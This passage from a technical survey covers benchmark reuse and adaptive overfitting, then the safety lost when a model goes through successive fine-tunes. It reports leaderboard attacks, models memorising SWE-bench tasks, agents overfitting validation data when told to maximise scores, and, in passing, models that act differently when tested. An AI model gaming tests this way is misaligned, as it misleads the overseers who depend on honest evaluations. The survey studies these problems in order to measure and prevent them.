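Dwork and colleagues also prove a simpler result, the *description-length bound*, which limits the leak without using privacy. If everything the developer has learned from the test set fits into $b$ bits, then at most $2^b$ different models could have resulted. Hoeffding's inequality covers all of them if one replaces $k$ with $2^b$. The bound requires no noise and no assumption about how the developer chose the models.

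The table shows the error that this allows for the final model's score on 10,000 items, at 95% confidence.

| What the developer learns from the test | Bits | Allowed error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.4 |
| Which of 1,000 models chosen in advance scored best | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 yes/no answers, at most ten of them "yes" | 78 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 unrestricted yes/no answers | 1,000 | 18.7 |

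The majority-vote attack belongs in the last row, since the attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above or below 50%. Its ten-point error is well within the 18.7 points allowed. The second-to-last row corresponds to SparseValidate, another algorithm from the same paper, which answers yes/no questions such as "Does this model do much worse on the held-out set?" and stops after a set number of "yes" answers. If nearly all the answers are "no", the whole sequence can be described briefly by listing where the few "yes" answers came.

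This bound gives usable numbers for the company with five updates a year and twelve candidates for each, if the engineers learn only which candidate did best in each round. There are then $12^5$, or about 250,000, possible outcomes, which is 18 bits. If the last model gives 20 harmful answers to the 500 requests, the company can be 95% confident that its true attack success rate is below about 10%. For a single model chosen in advance, the limit would be about 6%. If the engineers instead see all sixty scores, they could learn up to 540 bits, and the same result would rule out only rates above about 60%. The engineers are very unlikely to exploit the scores that thoroughly, but the bound has to hold even if they do.

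*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this kind of counting for AI agents that revise themselves and retake the same benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals only whether each revision passed, and divides an error budget over all possible sequences of these pass-or-fail decisions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* instead looks for the shortest description of the final model, which can be far shorter than the record of everything the developer saw.

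### The Ladder

Competition organisers can restrict feedback because a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to do this. If a new submission beats the current best score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old best again, so the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

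The proof counts the bits needed to describe everything a participant has seen, which is just when the best score improved and what the new scores were. With a margin of five points, the best score can improve at most about twenty times between 0% and 100%, so the description takes about 360 bits for 1,000 submissions. With 10,000 items, this guarantees an error of at most about 16 points. That guarantee is weak, since even the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error of only ten points. But the Ladder's guarantee covers all strategies and gets worse only slowly with more submissions. With the best choice of margin, the error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas the attack's error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with $\sqrt{k}$.

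Under the actual attack, the Ladder's error is far below 16 points. Among 1,000 random lists, an average of only about seven set a new record, and fewer do so by a clear margin, so the attacker learns nothing useful about the rest. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 scored labels, the attack strongly biased an ordinary leaderboard, while the error under the Ladder was no larger than expected from the best of that many random guesses. They used a version without a preset margin, which publishes a score if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

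The guarantee applies to one participant with one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

It also assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies tests with several criteria that users may weight as they like. A model that sets no record overall may be the best for someone who cares mostly about one criterion, so many more submissions can trigger an update. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required test size still grows only with $\log k$. But once the number of criteria is of order $\log k$, the required size grows with $\sqrt{k}$, as it does for answering every question.

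They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They submitted random routers, which send each prompt to one of two existing models, and their final entry was a majority vote of the routers. In one setting, the leaderboard revealed only new overall records. In the other, it revealed the task scores of every router that no earlier submission dominated across the tasks. The 90th-percentile gap between reused and held-out scores, averaged over the benchmarks, was 4.1 points in the first setting and 8.4 in the second. The attacker's entry came first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones in 49% of trials in the first setting and 95% in the second.

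Measuring different harms separately, as Gong and colleagues advise, therefore increases the risk of overfitting. Engineers who see a separate score for each harm, such as phishing or privacy leaks, have more chances to overfit than engineers who see only an overall record, even if the test requests are the same.

### How many questions one test set can answer

The Ladder avoids the hardest version of the problem, in which the owner must answer every question accurately. In that version, the owner can add independent noise to each score, and the test set size needed for $k$ adaptive questions then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A test set of $n$ items is therefore enough for on the order of $n^2$ questions, although the constant multiplying $n^2$ is tiny when the answers must be accurate.

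Dwork and colleagues also found a method that can answer exponentially many questions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient method can stay accurate for much more than $n^3$ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about $n^2$, which matches what added noise achieves. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

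The proofs construct an analyst who works out which items are in the sample using *fingerprinting codes*, which were invented to trace pirated films. A distributor marks every customer's copy differently, so that even a pirated copy mixed from several others identifies at least one of the customers whose copies were used. In the proofs, each question marks every possible item with a "yes" or a "no". A method that answers accurately has to use the marks on the items it holds, and its answers gradually reveal which items those are. Encryption hides the marks on all other items, so the method can't read them from the question. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about $n^2$ questions to identify each item, or about $n^3$ in total. Steinke and Ullman's analyst adjusts the marks along the way and identifies nearly all the items with about $n^2$ questions. The analyst can then ask a question on which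 the sample is completely unrepresentative.

The limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power if the data have enough attributes, on the order of $n^2$. With few attributes, the limit can disappear because a large enough sample represents the whole population well. Steinke and Ullman conclude that efficient methods for answering arbitrary adaptive questions "may as well be differentially private", since no efficient alternative can answer many more questions.

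The limit is also nearly tight in how it depends on accuracy. With Gaussian noise, the owner needs a test size of order $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ to keep every error below $\alpha$, so halving the error takes four times as many items. The earlier lower bound was only $\sqrt{k}/\alpha$. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) closes this gap up to a factor of $\log(1/\alpha)$.

The noise is necessary against an analyst with enough computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any method without randomness fail after about $n$ questions, up to logarithmic factors. If the analyst has realistic computing power, the owner can instead use random-looking numbers derived from the sample and still answer about $n^2$ questions.

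A developer who works in a few large batches needs far less data than these limits suggest. Dwork and colleagues give an efficient method for $k$ questions asked in $r$ rounds, where each round's questions depend only on answers from earlier rounds. The required test size grows with $r \log k$, even if the owner doesn't know where one round ends and the next begins. The company in the example trains sixty candidates in a year but looks at results only five times. The proofs of these limits also use an analyst who knows the population in advance and designs every question to reconstruct the test set, which the company's engineers aren't trying to do.

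## How much do reused benchmarks overfit in practice?

For almost ten years, researchers tuned image-recognition models on the test sets of the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and published their scores for others to beat. Worst-case theory allows severe adaptive overfitting under those conditions. Measuring how much had actually occurred required scoring the old models on new images that had not influenced anyone's choices.

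### New images and old competitions

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid online workers to label them using the original instructions. CIFAR-10 was well suited to copying because its images come from a larger collection with more detailed labels, as *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) points out.

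Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{change of population}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

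Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the true error rates in the populations they were drawn from. Sampling noise was about one percentage point, far too little to explain the drops.

Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages to separate adaptive overfitting from a change of population. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so adaptive overfitting should have hurt them most, but they lost the least accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% on the old test set to 95.5% on the new one, while an older method that didn't use deep learning fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models barely changed. They could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly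 by keeping only the easiest of their new photographs. The most likely explanation for the drops is that the new images were slightly harder.

This evidence is strongest for the best CIFAR-10 model, which lost only 2.9 points in total, so overfitting could have raised its score only slightly. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet, because the ranking and the slope would be the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same few points.

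Competitions avoid the problem of harder images. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores it reveals only at the end. The split is usually random, so both parts represent the same population and the gap between their scores estimates adaptive overfitting directly. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared these scores for 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

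The competitions showed little overfitting. In most of the 34 scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points of zero, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive. One speech-recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions for a public test set of 3,171 items, so a determined attacker would have had ample opportunity to overfit. Yet among the top tenth of its submissions, private scores tended to be slightly higher than public ones. In a contest for the insurer Allstate, which had about as many submissions, the top entries scored higher on the public test set, but only by about one point.

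Roelofs and colleagues found traces of overfitting with a more sensitive test. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of the same test set would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In the four largest contests, improbably large gaps were most common among the leading submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is what adaptive overfitting would produce. The gaps were still small, typically less than a point.

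Five of the accuracy competitions had large average gaps, and all five had unusual data. One didn't split its test set properly at random. Three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so the effective sample was very small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. The company with 500 harmful requests has far fewer than that, and the effective number is lower still if its staff wrote them by varying a few templates.

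### Leaked items and faulty tests

A heavily used benchmark can also become misleading for reasons unrelated to how often developers looked at their scores, most obviously because test items leak into the training data. In the equation above, a leak has the same effect as adaptive overfitting, because in both cases the model does better on these particular items than on the population. But adaptive overfitting works through the scores and usually needs many of them, while a model that trains on the items can memorise the answers before anyone has scored it.

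Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, showed this with HELM Lite, a suite of ten tests with public questions. They trained a small model of 69 million parameters directly on nine of the tests. It then scored 88.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the public leaderboard. On OpenBookQA, the test they left out, it scored 0%, compared with 97.2% for the leader. A limit on the number of score queries would not have prevented this.

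SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports, is a more consequential case. It was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping, neither of which is adaptive overfitting.

One problem with SWE-bench Verified is that many of its tests were wrong. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't specify. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already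 reached 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other reason is leakage. The tasks come from public code, which many developers use for training. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and look for signs that they had memorized the tasks. All three reproduced task descriptions or fixes in detail. Google's model reproduced details of both when given only a task's identification number.

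Private tasks would have prevented the leak, and better tests the wrong verdicts. A budget for test-set reuse would have prevented neither. It also would not help detect a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

### Picking the winner on the test set

Researchers often choose a model's hyperparameters by its test score, even though this breaks a textbook rule. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as how strongly each example changes the model. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect of choosing them this way in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026).

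In each run, they divided the data at random into training, validation and test sets, and trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings. They then compared the test scores of two versions, the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The difference is the inflation caused by tuning on the test set. It can't be negative, because the second version has the highest test score of the 30. They did 30 runs for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

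The average inflation ranged from about 0.1 to 2.8 points. It was smallest on CIFAR-10, at 0.2 points or less for every design, and largest on RTE, at 1.3 to 2.8 points. RTE is a language test with only 2,767 examples across training, validation and testing. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 winners on the new images from Recht's group, the test-tuned models' advantage was no longer distinguishable from noise.

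Tuning every design on the test set hardly affected the rankings. The top design stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of adjacent designs swapped places, both too close to tell apart. But 18 of the 40 designs moved up at least one place when each was the only one tuned this way.

In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was also smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, which Fregonara and colleagues take as a sign that it is mild. That is fair for a researcher comparing designs. It is less reassuring for a safety decision, because random variation averages out over several releases, while the inflation always makes the winner look better than it is. If a company compares each update with a predecessor it chose in the same way, much of the inflation may cancel. The inflation does not cancel when the company compares an update with a fixed limit, such as an attack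 success rate below 5%.

This experiment also covers only the mildest kind of reuse. The settings were random, so no version depended on the scores of earlier ones. Fregonara and colleagues note that a search guided by earlier results could overfit more.

### AI agents that run the experiments

AI agents now do that kind of guided search, and can repeat it hundreds of times without a break. Bertran, Roth and Wu studied such agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, published in June 2026. They gave a Claude agent a training set, starter code and a way to get scores on hidden validation examples, and let it improve its model over many rounds. They also scored the model on a separate set of examples and never showed the agent those scores. The eight datasets covered tables, images, text and a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. On all eight, the validation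 scores stayed close to the scores the agent never saw, throughout the search.

Their explanation is that good training strategies have short descriptions. An agent may see hundreds of scores but end up with a handful of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. If a few words can describe the strategy, the description-length bound applies to those words rather than to everything the agent saw.

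They tested this by having a second agent compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent received only this prompt and the training data. For 38 of 41 improvements the first agent had found, the third agent came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it. With an empty prompt, it did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

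This guarantee is weak. The formal bound has to allow for every possible 32-token string, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it permits an error of about 20 percentage points. It also covers the third agent's model, not the original. The experiment is better understood as evidence about how these agents work.

The other half of the study does produce a usable guarantee. The agent learned only whether each submitted model had beaten the best one so far, which is one bit per submission. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which also publishes the new score. On all eight datasets, the agents' final models were as good as those developed with full numerical scores, or slightly better.

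Bertran, Roth and Wu limited each run in advance to 50 submissions and seven improvements, whichever came first. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The agent's model at its $j$-th improvement therefore depends on the hidden examples only through the positions of the other $j - 1$ improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. That leaves $N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$ possible models. With $n$ hidden examples and an allowed failure probability $\delta_j$ for that improvement, the margin of error is

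$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

The error budget is a total failure probability of 5%, split equally among the seven improvements at about 0.7% each. For the first improvement, $2N_1/\delta_1$ is 280. Dividing its logarithm, 5.6, by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 2.4 points. The table continues the calculation for 5,000 examples.

| Improvement | Possible models | Margin of error (points) |
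|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The number of possible models grows 14-million-fold, but the margin only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that number. All seven margins hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

A more exact version for yes/no outcomes gives narrower margins when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. On CIFAR-10, where the final model was right about 94% of the time, it cut the last margin from 4.7 points to 2.5 or less. The observed gaps on the five classification datasets were between 0 and 1.9 points, all within their bounds. If the company with 500 requests used the same method and measured an attack success rate of 4%, the true rate could be as high as 7.7% at the first improvement and 12.6% at the seventh.

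This is a cumulative budget for a test set. The owner sets the limits beforehand, each improvement uses part of the budget, and the run stops at the seventh improvement. Choosing the limits after seeing the results would invalidate the guarantee.

Bertran, Roth and Wu also tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some datasets, they shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 examples to 200, or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the untouched examples. The agents had mostly just trained on the validation data. A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce any of these 38 results and 6 of the other 64.

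Failure to reproduce is therefore a promising warning sign, but this test was easy because the agents overfitted by using leaked items, which don't fit in a short prompt. The experiment doesn't show how much an equally aggressive agent would overfit if it saw only scores, or whether a short prompt would reveal that overfitting.

Ordinary reuse may do so little damage for other reasons too. Different people's models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may act like far fewer independent ones. Attacks that exploit reported scores also gain less when each question has many possible answers. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers mostly react to clear improvements over the current best, which would mean they follow the Ladder without knowing it. The success of one-bit feedback fits that idea well. But all of this evidence comes from benchmarks with one main score.

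### Several scores instead of one

When models have several scores, which one is best can depend on how the scores are weighted. Suppose a safety suite measures the attack success rate for phishing and for privacy leaks. Model A has rates of 10% and 90%, model B has 40% and 40%, and model C has 90% and 10%. A is best for someone who cares only about phishing, and C for someone who cares only about privacy. With equal weights, B wins by ten points. If the models arrive in that order, a leaderboard with equal weights doesn't need to reveal anything new when C arrives, but one that lets users choose the weights has to reveal something about all three models.

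Allouah and Duchi proved in September 2026 that the required test size for $k$ submissions jumps from the order of $\log k$ to the order of $\sqrt{k}$. Changes of leader like these explain the jump. Allouah and Duchi count how many models can take the lead one after another, each by a fixed margin under some choice of weights. That number can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, so about $\log k$ criteria are enough for all $k$ submissions to take the lead. The leaderboard then reveals information about every submission's score. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, the required test size rises from 14 to 1,000.

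Even if the leaderboard names only the best model, an attacker can estimate a hidden score. They can submit a second model with a known score next to the one of interest, see which wins, and repeat the comparison to narrow down the unknown score. Restricting how users can weight the criteria helps much more than hiding the scores. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, then with ten criteria and a margin of five points, the leader can change at most 201 times, however many models people submit.

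The table breaks down their attack with random routers by benchmark. Scalar feedback revealed only new overall records, while Pareto feedback revealed a router's task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final majority-vote router that came first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. On average, this happened in 95% of trials with Pareto feedback and 49% with scalar feedback.

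| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar | Routers revealed, Pareto | Routers revealed, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93% | 56% | 1,018 | 2.2 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88% | 76% | 529 | 2.3 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99% | 1% | 12,964 | 0.01 |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61% | 1,787 | 1.8 |

HELM Lite shows the mechanism most clearly. Hardly any routers set an overall record there, so scalar feedback gave the attacker almost nothing to combine, whereas Pareto feedback revealed about 13,000 routers on average. With Pareto feedback, the final router nearly always came first on the reused items, but its average rank on the held-out items was about fourth. The 76% for scalar feedback on LiveBench shows that a single score gives little protection when the test has only 204 reused items.

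Requiring a clear margin before revealing anything made the attack less effective. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin lowered the false-winner rate to 67% with Pareto feedback and 8% with scalar feedback. Larger margins lowered it further but also hid real improvements.

Safety teams usually want separate scores for each harm because an average can hide a serious weakness. But engineers who see every score for every candidate get even more information than Pareto feedback reveals. Suppose the company's 500 requests cover ten harms with 50 requests each, and all twelve candidates for an update have a true attack success rate of 4% on each harm. If their errors are independent, there is about an 81% chance that at least one candidate scores 0% on phishing, and the same chance for each of the other nine harms. An engineer who combined the training changes behind these apparent successes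 would unintentionally be doing something similar to the majority-vote attack.

How often this happens is unknown. Allouah and Duchi's attacker submitted up to 32,768 entries designed to exploit chance, while the company trains sixty candidates a year and is trying to make them safer. None of the studies above measured the reuse of a safety suite. Allouah and Duchi say that to settle the question for ordinary development, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and then check whether the gains persist on fresh examples. A company could do this with its own past candidates if it had kept them and had a list of requests that nobody had used to choose between them.

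## Does the safety lost in successive fine-tunes add up?

Testing the model on new requests can correct a misleading score, but it doesn't reverse the effects of fine-tuning. If a developer could limit the safety lost in each update, as a data holder limits the privacy lost with each answer, the sum of those limits would be a budget for the year.

### A limit that would add up

Suppose no update raises the log-probability of any output by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the prompt. Write $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ for the probability that version $t$ of the model answers prompt $x$ with output $y$. The condition is

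$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

Over $k$ updates in a row, the factors multiply to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum over the set $H$ of all harmful outputs, so the same factor limits it:

$$P_k(H) = \sum_{y \in H} \pi_k(y \mid x) \le \sum_{y \in H} e^{k\varepsilon}\, \pi_0(y \mid x) = e^{k\varepsilon} P_0(H).$$

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and then goes through ten updates, each with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The probability of a harmful answer can grow by a factor of at most $e^5$, or about 148, to roughly one in 6,700. The limit is much less useful for failures that are already common. The company's model starts the year with a 4% failure rate, and five such updates could raise that to 49%.

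This is more like *group privacy* than composition. Group privacy limits how far several people's records together can shift the probability of one output. The limit comes from changing the dataset one record at a time, with each change multiplying the output's probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Here, successive versions of the model take the place of successive datasets. A chain of models can't rely on the cancellation that, under composition, lets privacy losses grow with only the square root of the number of steps. If every update raises the log-probability of the same harmful output by 0.5, the total increase after ten updates is exactly 5.

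Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't meet the condition for any known $\varepsilon$. Training raises the probability of the example answers without a cap and changes other outputs as a side effect. Nobody can check every possible output, and checking a sample would miss the rare ones, where the limit is most useful. The derivation also assumes that the software samples answers according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most probable next word, a tiny change in the probabilities can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

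### Three tasks in six orders

Even without a guarantee, losses might still add up in practice. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in a row: completing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. After each task, they measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection.

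Every sequence left the model less safe. Averaged over the six orders, the rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral. How much each task changed the rate depended heavily on its place in the order. The table gives each task's change on Llama in percentage points, with two figures where the earlier tasks could differ.

| Task | Trained first | Trained second | Trained last |
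|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +24.6 | +1.7, +11.7 | −2.5, −14.2 |
| Summaries | +22.9 | 0.0, +11.7 | −0.8, +5.8 |
| Science questions | +4.6 | +4.2, +10.1 | +12.9, +21.7 |

If losses added up, all the numbers in each row would be the same. Adding the three figures for tasks trained first predicts a final rate of about 58% in every order, but the actual rates ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Adding log-ratios, as in the bound, gives an impossible 270%. On Mistral, simple addition predicts about 89%, but the actual rates ranged from 57.9% to 76.2%.

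Although these sums are all too high, addition can't be relied on to overestimate the loss. A developer who tried fine-tuning the original Llama on the science questions would have estimated a safety loss of 4.6 points, but the same fine-tuning caused almost five times that loss at the end of one sequence.

Some later tasks lowered the rate of harmful answers. Training Mistral on code, after science questions and summaries, reduced it from 72.9% to 57.9%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the model started refusing again, because the judge checks only for harmful content and also passes useless answers.

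Most of these figures come from a single training run, and with 240 requests the standard error is up to about three points. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one of the Llama sequences with three random seeds, the final rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Noise could explain the difference between 4.6 and 4.2, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between 4.6 and 21.7.

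### SafeAnchor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found steadier losses. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and then coding data, and gave it a safety score out of 100 that averages its refusals of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then to 61.5 and 43.6, each drop a little larger than the one before. Training on two further tasks, finance and science, lowered the score by less (10.9 and 7.8 points), probably because the model had little safety left to lose.

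The order hardly mattered, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. This result may differ from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado partly because the score averages three measures over five training runs, which smooths out differences that show up in a single rate from a single run. The tasks and models were also different.

With the SafeAnchor method, the model finished the three tasks at 85.2 instead of 43.6. The method works in five steps:

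1. It takes 500 safety examples, some of them refusals of harmful requests and some helpful answers to harmless ones, and calculates which small weight changes would most alter the probability of those answers. In each layer, about eight directions account for 90% of the effect.
2. While the model trains on a new task, the method removes the part of each update that points along those directions. If $g$ is the update that the task calls for and the columns of $V$ are the safety directions, the model receives $g - VV^\top g$. The method relaxes this projection in layers that matter less for safety.
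3. It adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to the safety examples.
4. After the task, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate is below 95% of the original model's, it trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data, and tests again.
5. It recalculates the safety directions and merges them with the old ones before the next task.

The fourth step is a simple budget. Its 5% allowance counts from the original model, so small losses can't add up undetected as they did under the company's two-point rule. But this step contributed little to the final score. The projection alone brought the score to 82.4, the penalty raised it to 83.7, and monitoring and repair added the last 1.5 points. In five runs of three tasks each, the monitor triggered only three repairs, each of which recovered between two and three points.

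It's also unclear exactly what the 5% refers to, because Guo and colleagues calculate the threshold from 91.4, the original model's three-part score, but the monitor measures only refusals. The monitor and the final refusal test also both draw on HarmBench. This overlap is probably a minor flaw, because the method never trains on the monitor's requests and makes only a few pass-or-fail decisions per run, so very little information can leak.

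SafeAnchor's losses were close to two points for each of the five tasks, the closest result in these experiments to a loss that adds up. But this is an observed average, and the method doesn't guarantee that a sixth task would also lead to a two-point loss.

### Why safety can fail suddenly

Projection assumes that safety depends on a few directions and that an update that avoids them is harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) that this assumption is reliable only at the very start of training.

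Near a well-aligned model, the safety lost through a weight change $\Delta\theta$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where the matrix $F$ is large in a few sensitive directions and close to zero in the rest. With billions of weights, a random change would almost entirely miss the sensitive directions. But training doesn't move at random. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by about

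$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the new task's error at the start, and $\nabla g$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term can have no component in the sensitive directions while the second, which reflects the curvature of the path, does. Movement in those directions then grows as $t^2$, so the safety loss, which depends on the square of that movement, grows as $t^4$.

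Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If ten equal stretches of training formed one such path, the first would cause 0.01% of the total loss and the last 34%. Extrapolating linearly from the early stretches would greatly underestimate the total loss.

The law covers only early training, and in its simplest form it assumes that the starting model is optimal for the safety skill. It describes a fall in the log-probability of ideal answers, which needn't match the change in attack success rate. It also doesn't carry over to a series of different updates, because each new dataset brings a new gradient, and a model that has already lost some safety is no longer at the optimum. Any small step in a sensitive direction reduces safety when the model starts at the optimum, but a step from elsewhere can also restore some of it. That fits the Llama results, where the first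 task always raised the attack success rate and later ones sometimes lowered it.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a sudden safety failure during fine-tuning. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and used the difference in weights to define a "danger" direction. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions and tracked how far its weights moved in that direction. At first the weights moved quickly, by about six units, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

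*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common picture from earlier work, in which safety is a basin with sharp edges. Inside the basin, the model tolerates changes to its weights. Once the weights cross the edge, the attack success rate jumps. This is a problem for a budget based on test results, because the tests can show almost no loss of safety until the weights cross the edge. Two updates could each take the model almost halfway to the edge and pass every test, and a third update of the same size would then break its safety.

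Springer and colleagues conclude that a projection calculated once protects the model only temporarily, because the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change. The SafeAnchor measurements support a milder version of this conclusion. The directions before and after three tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. Without the recalculation in step five, the final score was 80.1 instead of 85.2, so even an outdated projection prevented most of the loss.

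### Does safety replay restore the budget?

A model trained on a new task tends to get worse at old ones, which machine learning researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as the old task and applies existing remedies for forgetting. One is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training data.

Earlier studies of replay covered one new task at a time. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extended it to their three-task sequences and distinguished two forms. They added the same 500 stored examples to the data for every task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. *Supervised replay* trains the model to give the stored answers. *Distillation* trains it to match the numerical scores that the original model assigned to each possible next word in those answers.

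The table shows the results after three tasks, averaged over three of the orders. The harmless requests are 500 prompts that look dangerous but aren't, taken from the benchmark OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
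| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

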